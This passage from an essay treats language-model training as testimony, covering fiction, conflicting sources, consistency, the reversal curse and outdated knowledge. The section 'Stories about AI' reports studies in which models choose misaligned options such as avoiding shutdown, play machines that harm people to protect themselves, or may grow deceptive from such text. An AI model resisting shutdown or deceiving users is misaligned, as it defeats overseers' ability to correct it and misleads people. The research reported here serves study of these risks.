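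Anti-reductionists don't require hearers to remember their sources, but they expect hearers to give up default trust when they encounter defeaters. Ines can meet this condition fairly well because she remembers some sources, especially recent or important ones. Someone who immediately forgot every source could never respond to the news that one of them was unreliable, so it would be odd to call her alert to defeaters. An ordinary model is more like that person than like Ines.

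Losing the source matters least under reliabilism, which requires only that the whole process yield mostly true beliefs. Yet even Goldman's treatment of Sally is hard to apply here. Her belief came from either the good newspaper or the tabloid, while a model's belief about broccoli may come from both and many other pages, so a reliabilist has to judge the mixture. Retracted claims are probably a small part of it, and a model that repeats them can still be reliable on average. But it may be unreliable on those claims, and forgetting the source removes the most obvious way to tell them apart from the rest.

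## Fiction, irony and role-play in the corpus

Many sentences in a corpus, unlike those in a retracted article, were never claims. Novelists describe events that never took place, satirists write the opposite of what they mean, and players in forum games post as wizards and smugglers. A reader who believed these sentences would have misunderstood them. They don't meet Coady's definition of testimony, and Burge's Acceptance Principle doesn't cover them because nobody presents them as true. Training still lowers the model's loss on them in the same way as on an encyclopaedia.

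### Pretended assertions

John Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) gives the best-known account of what novelists are doing. It compares a report in the *New York Times* with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which Second Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White potters about a garden near Dublin in April 1916. Both writers use words almost entirely literally, but only the reporter makes assertions. She commits herself to the truth of what she writes and to believing it, she must be able to give evidence for it, and it shouldn't be something everyone already knows. Murdoch takes on none of these commitments. She pretends to make assertions without meaning to deceive anyone, and she and her readers share conventions that suspend the usual rules. A liar breaks these rules without any such conventions.

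A novel can also contain real claims. Searle identifies them by asking what would count as a mistake. Murdoch made no mistake if her Lieutenant Chase-White never existed, but if Sherlock Holmes goes from Baker Street to Paddington by a geographically impossible route, Conan Doyle has made one. Searle thinks Tolstoy makes a genuine assertion in the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families. A competent reader therefore can't decide once for the whole book whether its sentences are real claims.

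Searle also holds that whether a text is fiction depends on what the author intended, and not on any property of the text. This is a claim about what fiction is, so a learner that has only text can still find good evidence of the author's intentions there, such as the phrase "Once upon a time" or a detailed report of a stranger's private thoughts. The evidence is weakest where a writer imitates some other kind of text, as satirists do when they write mock news.

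For the same reason, it is hard to say how much of a corpus is fiction. Few web pages are labelled as fiction or nonfiction, so a program that sorts them has to rely on clues too. The total also depends on what counts as fiction. Searle includes jokes and comic books, and the web has many jokes.

### What is true in a story

Someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street has got the stories right, even though Holmes never existed. David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in Fiction*, suggests that such remarks have an unspoken prefix, "in the Holmes stories". A remark with that prefix is true if it holds in certain possible worlds where someone tells the stories as known fact. The relevant worlds are those that differ least from our own, or from the world as the community that produced the stories believed it to be. The Thames runs through Holmes's London whether or not Conan Doyle mentions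 it, because moving the river would be a needless change. If we go by the community's beliefs, a ship might sail off the edge of the Earth in a tale from people who thought it was flat.

Lewis later saw storytelling as a game in which the teller pretends to pass on history and the audience pretends to learn it. *Truth in Fiction Reprised* (2022) argues that his account survives the standard objections if it is developed this way. The audience can combine sources, as historians do. If a tale doesn't say whether its dragon breathes fire, readers may assume it does because dragons in other tales do.

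A competent reader uses facts about the world to fill out a story, and usually keeps the prefix "in the story" on whatever she takes away, though sometimes she can drop it. In his *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis points out that readers can learn from a well-informed author if both understand that the fiction will keep to the facts on general questions. A story can also put into words something for which a reader already had plenty of evidence. But the author may be mistaken or may abuse the understanding, and a reader with misleading evidence may find a falsehood convincing as soon as she reads it. A human reader can also check a novelist's remarks about jealousy against her own experience, which a text-only model can't do.

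Irony can add a second layer of pretence to fiction. Lewis discusses a comic song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts that he is the best at riding, branding, shearing and everything else. The audience should conclude that, in the song, Dave is lying. Lewis admits that he can't explain how pretending to be a man who is pretending differs from pretending to be a man who is telling the truth. Satire often depends on the same difference. The words of the boast are the same in either case, so a network could recognise the joke only from the surrounding text, such as increasingly absurd boasts or a listener's comment below the lyrics.

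### False facts from short stories

People who understand fiction still pick up false facts from it. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read short stories containing correct and incorrect information about the real world, then took a general knowledge test after a short delay. Readers were more likely to give an answer, right or wrong, if they had seen it in a story, and reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect. They were aware of using the stories, but they also became more inclined to think they had known the answers before the experiment, even when the answer was an error that people rarely gave without reading the story.

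Warnings do little to stop readers from learning errors from fiction. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), telling students that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories less. Giving them easier stories, which should have left them more attention for checking, didn't help either. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, note that readers pick up errors even when the errors contradict well-known facts.

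These experiments tested claims about the real world, which Searle would count as the author's mistakes if they were wrong. Relying on a story for such claims is often reasonable, since novelists usually get real geography right. So a model that picks up a wrong date from a historical novel is not obviously worse than a human reader. Dropping the prefix and reporting Chase-White as a real officer would be a much worse error.

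### Predicting a novel and predicting an encyclopaedia

Just as a network could lower its loss by telling an encyclopaedia from a quiz forum, it can do so by telling novels from reference works. For a text that must be one or the other,

P(next word) = P(novel) × P(next word in a novel) + P(reference work) × P(next word in a reference work)

where every probability takes account of the text so far. Suppose the text reads "The dragon breathed", and that the next word is "fire" with probability 0.9 in a novel and 0.05 in a reference work on Komodo dragons, which are large lizards. If the two kinds of text are equally likely, "fire" has a probability of about 0.48. If an earlier mention of a knight makes a novel 99% likely, this rises to 0.89. If a Latin species name makes a novel only 1% likely, it falls to 0.06.

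Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models make similar inferences about authors. He imagined an encyclopaedia in which a third of the writers believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fit the first kind of author, 33% fit the second, and 36% fit only the third, roughly matching the mix of authors. A probe at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author 98% of the time.

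Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on such a corpus to have its own belief about a disputed statement. The beliefs belong to the authors it is modelling at the time.

Unlike the contributors to this toy encyclopaedia, novelists don't write what they believe. But a network could predict the text of a novel very well by treating the novelist as someone who believes every word. This is close to Lewis's rule, which also has us suppose that the story is told as known fact. To predict well, the network therefore needs to represent novels as fiction only where the difference affects the text, such as when a review discusses the plot or an encyclopaedia calls Holmes a fictional detective. A corpus contains a lot of such text about famous novels but may contain none about a story on an obscure forum.

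In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues extended Andreas's idea to truthfulness. They proposed that careful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, from which a model can learn a "truthful persona" that covers them all. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to questions that often attract popular misconceptions, then tested it on unrelated questions. According to an automated judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, but fell to 10% when the model was fine-tuned on false answers instead.

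Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of this improvement may be shallow, because "no" is often the right answer to questions with a false premise. On a second set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, but training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The researchers define untruthful text as plausible misinformation that could mislead people, so their results concern folklore and conspiracy theories more than novels.

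### Invented events in ordinary prose

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied what models retain from invented material. They had GPT-4o make up 100 events, including one about ice cream carts run by AI, and write about them in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained existing models further on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text, and asked the models four-option multiple-choice questions.

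The researchers trained models on documents covering two-thirds of the events and held back the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on the events in the training documents, and almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, on the events held back. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what such documents tend to be like, and at most a small part came from learning what happened in them. The comparison is less reliable because some wrong options were easy to rule out, and "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of the questions, regardless of topic.

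The form of the documents also mattered. Training on structured lists of the invented facts improved the answers least, even though the model had nearly memorised the lists. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that training instils a false claim more effectively with many kinds of document than with paraphrases of one.

The documents imitated factual writing and didn't mark the events as invented, so the study can't show whether a model keeps a novel's claims separate from factual ones. A better test would train one model on facts placed in marked fiction and another on the same facts in news reports. A label alone may not help much, since Mayne and colleagues found that models came to treat claims as true even when their training documents explicitly called them false. In the SMeL Test, Gemini recognised a piece of fan fiction as fiction and still took a grant programme from it. Pretraining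 might still teach the distinction better than these experiments suggest, because the corpus also contains people discussing stories as stories. Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether material like theirs would have any observable effect in a trillion-token corpus, where its share might be 0.0005% instead of 5%.

### Stories about AI

Stories can affect what a model does without giving it false beliefs. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. Its developers sketch the character in an opening prompt, and the model fills in the rest from the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its corpus. Science fiction has many machines that attack people to protect themselves, so a chatbot given a suitable prompt will play one. Shanahan and colleagues mainly had models without post-training in mind.

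Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a related idea by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on an unfiltered corpus, one on a corpus with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems facing a hard choice and behaving badly in one model's corpus and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options. One option, such as avoiding being shut down, was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the system's developers or users would want. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any post-training. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

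| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Both 45% and 51% are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and the extra documents about bad behaviour made no difference to results on the second set of questions. The documents about good behaviour had a much clearer effect, which persisted after post-training. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the post-trained model that had seen these documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the unaltered corpus. The model trained on extra bad behaviour also did better than the unaltered one after the same post-training, so early exposure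 to such stories is not always harmful.

These models were small and answered questions with two options, and Tice and colleagues had the budget to train each version only once. The experiment also doesn't isolate fiction, because the added documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction and film plots. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, but that figure doesn't show how much fiction the corpus contained, because much of the removed text was presumably factual writing about AI, and the filter left in any novel without a machine or a similar villain.

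It would be odd to describe the change in behaviour as accepting testimony. A film plot about a treacherous computer doesn't assert that real computers are treacherous, and a model can learn to play the part without believing any such claim. But unlike the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, a claim about AI can become truer because people write it. If enough people write that AI systems deceive their users, a model trained on that text may become more deceptive.

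### What a plain answer asserts

On the role-play account, a chatbot that answers "Canberra" is playing an assistant who knows some geography. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish people who say something false in good faith, people who lie, and people who tend to make things up. They think only the last description applies directly to a chatbot, because there is no speaker with beliefs and intentions behind the character. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan contrasts the chatbot with a human actor, who is always a particular person underneath the role.

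Their example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't have to settle on one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. They concede that a hidden note would solve this, and models that reason before answering can now write one. But committing to an object for one game is still far from having a settled view about Australia.

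Searle holds that nobody can pretend without intending to, so a system with no intentions can't pretend or assert. Conan Doyle could pretend to be Dr Watson because he had intentions of his own. Searle's theory therefore doesn't support treating a chatbot's answers as pretended assertions, even if the chatbot is always playing a part. Ruyant's account of chatbot output as make-believe points toward that view.

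Searle's test of what counts as a mistake is more useful here, because people can apply it without knowing what goes on inside the model. If a chatbot playing a vampire gives its age as 400, nobody corrects it. If it answers a plain question by saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the user and the developer will both call that a mistake. Similarly, a shop assistant's cheerfulness may be an act, but if she gives you the wrong closing time, she has misinformed you. We can therefore hold a chatbot's plain answers to the standards of assertion even if its personality is a performance. Those answers may still fall short of full assertions if Sparrow and Flenady are right that a machine can't commit itself to what it says.

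On the role-play account, an invented character can also pass on real testimony. Shanahan and colleagues expect a chatbot to name Paris as the capital of France because this appears many times in its corpus, in places where accuracy matters. An answer about a little-known smuggler is less reliable, because it may come from a local history, a novel or a forum game. If Ines couldn't remember whether she had read about him in a history or a novel, she would have a reason not to repeat what she had read. A model could hold back for the same reason only if training had left some trace of the difference between the two kinds of source.

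## Conflicting sources and answers that change with the wording

Suppose Ines does find the smuggler in two local histories, but one says he died in 1784 and the other says 1786. She can weigh the two books, suspend judgment, or try to find out which is mistaken, but she can't reasonably believe both. An anti-reductionist would say that each book is a defeater for the other, so Ines loses her default right to believe either date until she has some reason to prefer one. A reductionist would say that she needed a reason to believe either book even before she found the conflict.

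Probability theory shows how the weighing works. Suppose the first historian gets 90% of dates right and the second 60%, they worked independently, and one of the two dates is correct. The odds in favour of 1784 are then

(0.9 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6) = 6 : 1

which is a probability of about 86%. If Ines learns that the second historian misread a faded 4 in the parish register, the conflict disappears and she can simply believe the first.

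If two books disagree about a date, a network trained on one copy of each, with nothing to tell them apart, reaches its lowest loss by giving each date a probability of 0.5. When a user asks for the year, software that draws tokens at random will still produce one of the two dates, and may produce the other next time, even though the equal probabilities look like suspended judgment.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict that Xu and colleagues distinguished in a 2024 survey. A document in the prompt can contradict what the model learned in training, two documents in the prompt can contradict each other, or the model's parametric knowledge (what it can answer from its weights alone) can be inconsistent. Researchers detect this last kind, called intra-memory conflict, when a model's answer to a question changes with the wording. According to *Where Knowledge Collides*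 (2026), intra-memory conflict comes mainly from conflicting information in the training data, and very few studies have examined it.

### Which version a model learns

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora each wrong solution had its own random mistake, while in others all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

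He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every wrong solution that his error-making program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(all possible wrong solutions))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when the errors in its corpus were scattered and 49% when they followed a consistent false rule. A more common test checks only whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong one. The model did so 87% of the time when the errors were scattered, but that figure greatly exaggerates its preference for correct solutions.

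The correct solution kept some of its advantage when scattered errors outnumbered it. These figures come from a slightly different set of problems.

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Share expected from frequency alone | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% |

When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the model's preference depended on how common they were. It rated the false solution as more probable in 72% of pairs when the rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it produced 80%. Krestnikov found the same susceptibility to consistent errors in ordinary prose. He made false copies of Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names throughout, such as every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of true and false paragraphs showed no preference for the true ones.

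A correct answer therefore seems to benefit because independent mistakes tend to differ. A careful listener would also give a claim more credit if the people who deny it can't agree on an alternative. But a false story that spreads by copying is consistent, and Krestnikov's models had almost no defence against such stories. The evidence comes only from small models and mostly from mathematics. One corpus with a single false rule did produce a modest preference for the correct answer, which Krestnikov can't explain. He has also withdrawn several claims from an earlier version because they failed his later checks.

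Conflicting claims in a real corpus also differ in style. For *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each. Five newspaper-style texts might give a person's birthplace as Nanjing, while five novel-style texts gave it as Paris. After fine-tuning on all the texts, Llama 2 7B assigned the newspaper version a higher probability for 64% of the facts. It favoured correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones for 60%. Slocum and colleagues found that citing famous institutions made no difference to what a model learned, but their documents all agreed, so the appearance of a source may matter mainly when sources disagree.

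Li and colleagues suspected that models favour newspapers because newspapers usually agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting claims to two groups of made-up newspapers and added neutral texts that supported one group more often than the other. The model then favoured the better-supported group even on claims about people the neutral texts gave no information about. The original preference for newspapers reversed when neutral texts supported novels nine times as often as newspapers. These results agree with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with random tags.

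*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that very small models learn facts that fit a general pattern, such as that robins can fly, faster than they learn exceptions. Hume's Indian prince similarly refused to believe the first reports of frost because they didn't fit his experience. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models are more likely to recall a fact correctly the more often it appears in the corpus, and that this pattern forms early in training.

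Neither Krestnikov nor Li and colleagues tested whether it matters which version comes last. In principle it could matter a lot. Suppose each document moves a model 5% of the way toward certainty in the date it gives. A model that starts with a probability of 0.5 for 1784, then trains on 20 documents for 1784 followed by 20 for 1786, ends at about 0.29, although the corpus is evenly split. Developers normally shuffle their documents, which removes most of this effect, but it could return when they fine-tune a finished model on new text.

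### The same question in other words

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) explains why ordinary training doesn't make a model consistent. Wikipedia and Reddit differ in style and sometimes contradict each other on facts. A model trained on both can imitate each style well and give contradictory answers in the two styles, like the network that learned from an encyclopedia and a quiz forum. A casually worded question about Australia might therefore get the wrong answer more often than a formal one.

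To measure this, researchers can put a question to a model in several wordings and compare the answers in pairs:

consistency = pairs of wordings with the same answer / all pairs of wordings

Five wordings of the question "What is the capital of Australia?" make ten pairs. If a model answers "Canberra" to four wordings and "Sydney" to the fifth, the answers match in six pairs, so its consistency is 60%. If it wrongly answers "Sydney" to all five, its consistency is 100%, so a high score doesn't show that the answers are true.

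In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Rewording the questions usually changed a model's overall accuracy only a little, but its individual answers switched between right and wrong at rates that reached more than 23%. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and gets 70 right both times, 10 right only in the first wording, 10 right only in the second, and 10 wrong both times. Its accuracy is 80% with either wording, but whether it gets 20 of the questions right depends on the wording.

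Faghih and colleagues also found that models often got a question right in at least one wording, which they take to suggest that the models have the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. This is plausible, but extra attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. Someone who guesses independently five times on a question with four options will be right at least once 76% of the time. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) more cautiously treats changes in a model's answers between wordings as a practical sign that its grasp of a fact is unstable, because directly establishing whether a model knows something is so hard.

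It is unclear how far newer models have solved the problem. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared asking a question directly with breaking it into steps. Larger models were more consistent, but even the most advanced ones contradicted themselves fairly often. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) varied the supposed identity of the person asking and found no reliable improvement with size or release date, although the three most consistent models (Grok-4, Grok-3 and GPT-5) were all recent and reason before answering. These findings don't conflict, because the two studies measured different things.

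A model's answer can also depend on what else it is asked at the same time. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared simple questions with longer requests that asked for the same facts together. Accuracy fell from 51% for facts early in the response to 30% for later ones. Few people would forget a date because they had been asked for four others first, though a tired person might also do worse toward the end of a long questionnaire.

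### The reversal curse

Someone who reads that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can say both who his mother is and who her famous son is. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, which they called the reversal curse.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that describing the reversal curse as a failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A" is slightly misleading. "Canberra is a city" doesn't imply that a city is Canberra, so a model that doesn't reverse the sentence has made no mistake. A fair test uses a relation and its inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of".

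Most language models learn to predict text from left to right, and *DiffER* (2026) describes explanations that attribute the reversal curse to this. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is" teaches a model to predict her name from his, but does little to help it predict his name from hers. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, are less prone to the problem but still show it. Researchers are still working on remedies for left-to-right models, including one proposed in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026).

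The reversal curse now matters less in practice for well-known facts. Gemini-3-Pro did well on the popular facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, which included reversed questions, when it could reason first. But popular facts often appear in a corpus in both directions, so this result doesn't show that the model can reverse a fact that appeared in only one direction in its training data.

The reversal curse is awkward for the view that pretraining gives a model the content of testimony. Someone who accepts that one person is another's mother has learned a fact about both of them. A model that can answer in only one direction seems to have learned something narrower, closer to how a sentence continues. People show a milder version of this when they can translate a French word into English but can't recall the French word from the English one.

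### Three histories of a fire

A model can be inconsistent even if every source in its corpus is consistent. Suppose three histories discuss a warehouse fire. P is the claim that the fire started in the cellar, and Q is the claim that the watchman was asleep.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second history | Yes | No | No |
| Third history | No | Yes | No |
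| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each historian's views are consistent, but a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q and a majority rejects their conjunction. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) discusses this result, known as the discursive dilemma, as a problem for groups that vote on several connected questions.

A network that learned from the three books in equal proportion would give P and Q each a probability of 2/3, and both together 1/3. These probabilities are consistent, and they would suit a reader who thought each book equally likely to be right throughout. The contradiction appears when software converts each probability into a yes or no by picking the likelier answer. One user then reads that the fire started in the cellar, another that the watchman was asleep, and a third that the two things did not both happen. A historian would notice that she had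 three conflicting accounts, and would either choose one or leave the matter open.

### Models trained on their own conclusions

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) suggest that this may explain some contradictions in real models. They report that one model, XLM-Roberta, put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw, three claims that few writers can have believed together.

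To study the mechanism, Betz and Richardson simulated groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors who wrote in a tiny artificial language about the order of 200 items, which they suggest thinking of as tennis players ranked by height. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the players and wrote only what she believed. The researchers trained 120 small models, each on one group's writings, and treated the probability a model gave to "taller" in the blank between two players' names as its degree of belief that the first was taller than the second.

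These probabilities were close to the share of authors who held each view, as long as most authors had a view. Some models violated as many as one in five of the constraints imposed by transitivity, the rule that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Models tended to break the rule more often when they were trained on groups whose combined votes broke it more often. The correlation was 0.54, which supports the explanation but leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

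Betz and Richardson's test of transitivity is stricter than probability theory requires. Take three statements that can't all be true, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. They count this as a violation because the two lowest add up to more than 1. But since at most two of the statements can be true, the three probabilities only have to add up to no more than 2, which they do. Some of the violations may therefore reflect reasonable uncertainty between authors.

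A second study, Betz and Richardson's *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), largely answers this worry because it also tests whether models obey the laws of probability. The pretrained models often didn't. For example, their confidence in a statement could change when two sentences before it were swapped.

In both studies, Betz and Richardson then trained the models on their own output. They prompted a model with statements to which it assigned high probability, had it generate more, and trained it on those. In one set of groups with 15 authors, this cut transitivity violations from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the authors' texts did not produce a comparable improvement. Betz and Richardson compare the process to reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of gradually adjusting beliefs until they fit together.

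The 2023 study also introduced a new statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. When the models continued training on their own output, they came to accept the statement and adjusted related beliefs with little loss of consistency. When they trained only on the new statement and a sample of their earlier beliefs, transitivity violations more than quadrupled. Teaching a model a correction may create new contradictions unless the model also works out what follows from it.

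A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The simulated players had no true heights, so these experiments couldn't show whether the models' new rankings were closer to the truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental support for a link between reflective equilibrium and accuracy. This link is plausible if most of what a model has learned is right, because the easiest way to remove a contradiction is then often to drop the false claim. But Krestnikov's false rule was also perfectly consistent, and Ines could make her notes on the smuggler consistent by writing 1786 on every page.

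### Whether an unstable answer is a belief

Betz and Richardson (2023) conclude that the pretrained models of the time did not qualify as believers, because their output was inconsistent. One way to fill in the argument is that someone who believes the smuggler died in 1784 will give that year however you ask, and will also deny that he was alive in 1785. A model that answers 1784 to one wording and 1786 to another has no single answer that we could call its belief, only tendencies to complete particular sentences in particular ways. If so, the model has no belief that testimony could justify.

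One reply is that people are inconsistent too. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis says he once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Nobody would conclude that he had no beliefs about the street. Lewis thought his beliefs had broken into fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations.

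Lewis, however, changed his mind when he put the three beliefs together, whereas a model's correction usually lasts only until the conversation ends. Betz and Richardson's experiments suggest that further training can remove many contradictions more lastingly, and they were willing to call the retrained models rational believers. Inconsistency therefore looks like a fault in particular models at particular stages, not proof that no model could have beliefs.

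The argument from inconsistency is also stronger for some questions than for others. Even at the highest rate that Faghih and colleagues report, a model's answers to about three-quarters of the questions did not switch between right and wrong. Inconsistent answers about a smuggler are a poor reason to deny that a model has a belief about Canberra. If formal wordings reliably produce the encyclopedia's answer and casual wordings produce the forum's, the model has kept a record of what two groups of people say without settling which is right. If the answers change with no pattern, it is hard to credit the model with either a belief or a record.

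### Confidence and disagreement

Ines could tell people that the date is uncertain, which would acknowledge the conflict between her two books without resolving it. A model could do the same if its confidence reflected how much its sources disagree.

There is some evidence that it does. *Where Knowledge Collides* cites a test called DynamicQA, on which models were less certain about disputable facts than about settled ones. But Betz and Richardson found that their pretrained models were mostly overconfident compared with the authors they learned from. Betz and Richardson measured confidence as the average of (1 − 2x)² over many statements, where x is the probability given to each statement, so the score rises as probabilities move away from 0.5. If three out of five authors think one player is taller, x is 0.6 and the authors' score is 0.04. A model that gives the same statement a probability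 of 0.9 scores 0.64. Training the models on their own output reduced the overconfidence, though confidence gradually rose again after a sharp initial drop.

The models did worst where they had the least evidence. When more than two-thirds of the authors had expressed a view, a model's probability typically differed from the authors' vote by 0.10 to 0.15. When no author had expressed a view about a pair of players, the vote counted as 0.5, but the model's probability typically differed from that by 0.34 to 0.42, so the model often strongly favored an answer that no author had given. Some of these answers may have been sensible guesses, for instance if one player came near the top of several rankings and the other near the bottom of others. Betz and Richardson also cite Shwartz and Choi, who argue that models' confidence fits the corpus well for frequent claims but is systematically biased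 for rare ones.

Even a well-judged probability doesn't show whether a model's sources conflict or it has none. A model may give 1784 a probability of 0.5 because half its sources give that year, or because it has no information and is choosing between two plausible dates. The difference matters to Ines, who can look for the mistake if her books conflict but needs to find a book if she has none.

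These studies measured probabilities inside the model, which may differ from the confidence the model expresses to a user. When a model writes "historians disagree about the date", its doubt may also be inherited testimony, learned from a historian who described the disagreement, rather than a report of a conflict in its own weights.

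## Testimony that has gone out of date

Two newspapers that name different people as health minister can both be right if one is older than the other, whereas two histories that give different years for a smuggler's death can't. Suppose a reporter wrote in 2019 that Anna Berg is health minister, and Carl Dahl replaced her in 2023. Someone who repeats the reporter's sentence in 2026 says something false, even though it was true when the reporter wrote it.

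An undated claim such as "Berg is health minister" is true only while Berg holds the office, but the dated claim "In 2019 Berg was health minister" stays true after she leaves. If Ines finds a 2019 newspaper in the attic, she can use its date to turn its undated claims into dated ones. She also knows which claims are likely to still be true, so she would rely on the paper for the name of the river that runs through the capital, but not for the name of the minister.

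A model has to infer the date that Ines reads at the top of the page. Many web pages carry no date, so the model has only clues such as the other people and events a page mentions. It also has to keep the date attached to the claim, which is a separate difficulty. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on what a medical guideline from a stated earlier year had recommended. Their accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current guidelines. Newer medical advice seems to have largely displaced the old in these models, but in other cases the outdated claim often persists.

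### Eighty old documents and twenty new ones

Suppose Berg was minister for four years, and Dahl had been minister for one year when the developers stopped collecting text. Each year, writers produced 20 documents that name the current minister without giving a date. The corpus has 80 documents that name Berg and 20 that name Dahl. If nothing else distinguishes the documents, the network learns these proportions, as it did with Canberra and Sydney. It gives Berg a probability of 0.8, even though it also trained on the newer documents.

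Unlike the documents that named Sydney, these were all correct when they were written. A model can therefore give a false answer even if every document in its corpus was accurate at the time.

If people wrote about both ministers at the same rate, Dahl would have as many mentions as Berg only after four years in office. Dates on the documents would help, since the model could learn to predict "Berg" after 2019 and "Dahl" after 2023. But a user who asks "Who is the health minister?" gives no date, so the model also needs to estimate when the question is being asked.

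### Why a cutoff is not one date

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguish this from the effective cutoff, which can differ between sources. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, for example, is the date of the version of Wikipedia that best matches what the model learned.

To estimate it, they took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well a model predicted the opening of each version, using perplexity:

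perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. Cheng and colleagues dropped the most extreme 2.5% of scores at each end, averaged the rest for each month, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff. The low point is often broad, so they advise reading it as a range of dates.

The developers of RedPajama, an open model, included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but the model was best at predicting versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents came from before 2023.

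Much of this old text arrived in new collections of web pages. Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web, collects whatever is online at the time, including Wikipedia articles that other sites copied years ago. The developers of one Falcon model excluded Wikipedia's own site but still collected its articles, because other sites had reproduced them.

Software that removes duplicates often misses copies of an article that differ only in spacing or footnote numbers, so several old versions can survive beside one new version. Removing duplicates can also make a model more out of date. The developers of the Pile, a training corpus, deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it matched March 2020 closely. When developers removed the repeats and trained again, the effective cutoff moved earlier, because the stray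 old copies now made up more of the total.

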